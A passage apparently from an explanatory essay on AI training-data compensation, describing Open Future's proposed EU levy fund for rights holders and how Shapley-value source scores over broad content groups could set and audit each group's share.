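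A week later, the think tank Open Future proposed a levy in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026). Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund, wherever they trained the models. In return, owners could no longer opt publicly available content out of training. Content behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme, and its owners could still license it. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt until someone sold access to the models.

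Most of the fund would go to creators and other rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Open Future argues that individual licences mostly benefit the largest developers and owners, and that no licensing market can cover most of the content in a training set. The case for licences is that they let owners refuse, and that some markets may work. Brinsa notes that in 2025 the US Copyright Office preferred to let voluntary licensing develop. The levy's rate and the size of each share are still undecided.

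Source scores could help set those shares if the players were broad groups, such as newspapers, nonfiction books and scientific papers. Exact Shapley values for ten groups would take 1,023 proxy models. Because the law would fix the total, no owner would have to report a cost. An auditor could also detect cheating more easily. With ten equal groups, cutting one group's score to zero could add as much as 0.1 to the squared error, and by the earlier count the auditor could detect that with roughly 100 models. The collecting societies would still argue over the groups and the test, and they would need a separate rule for paying individual authors.
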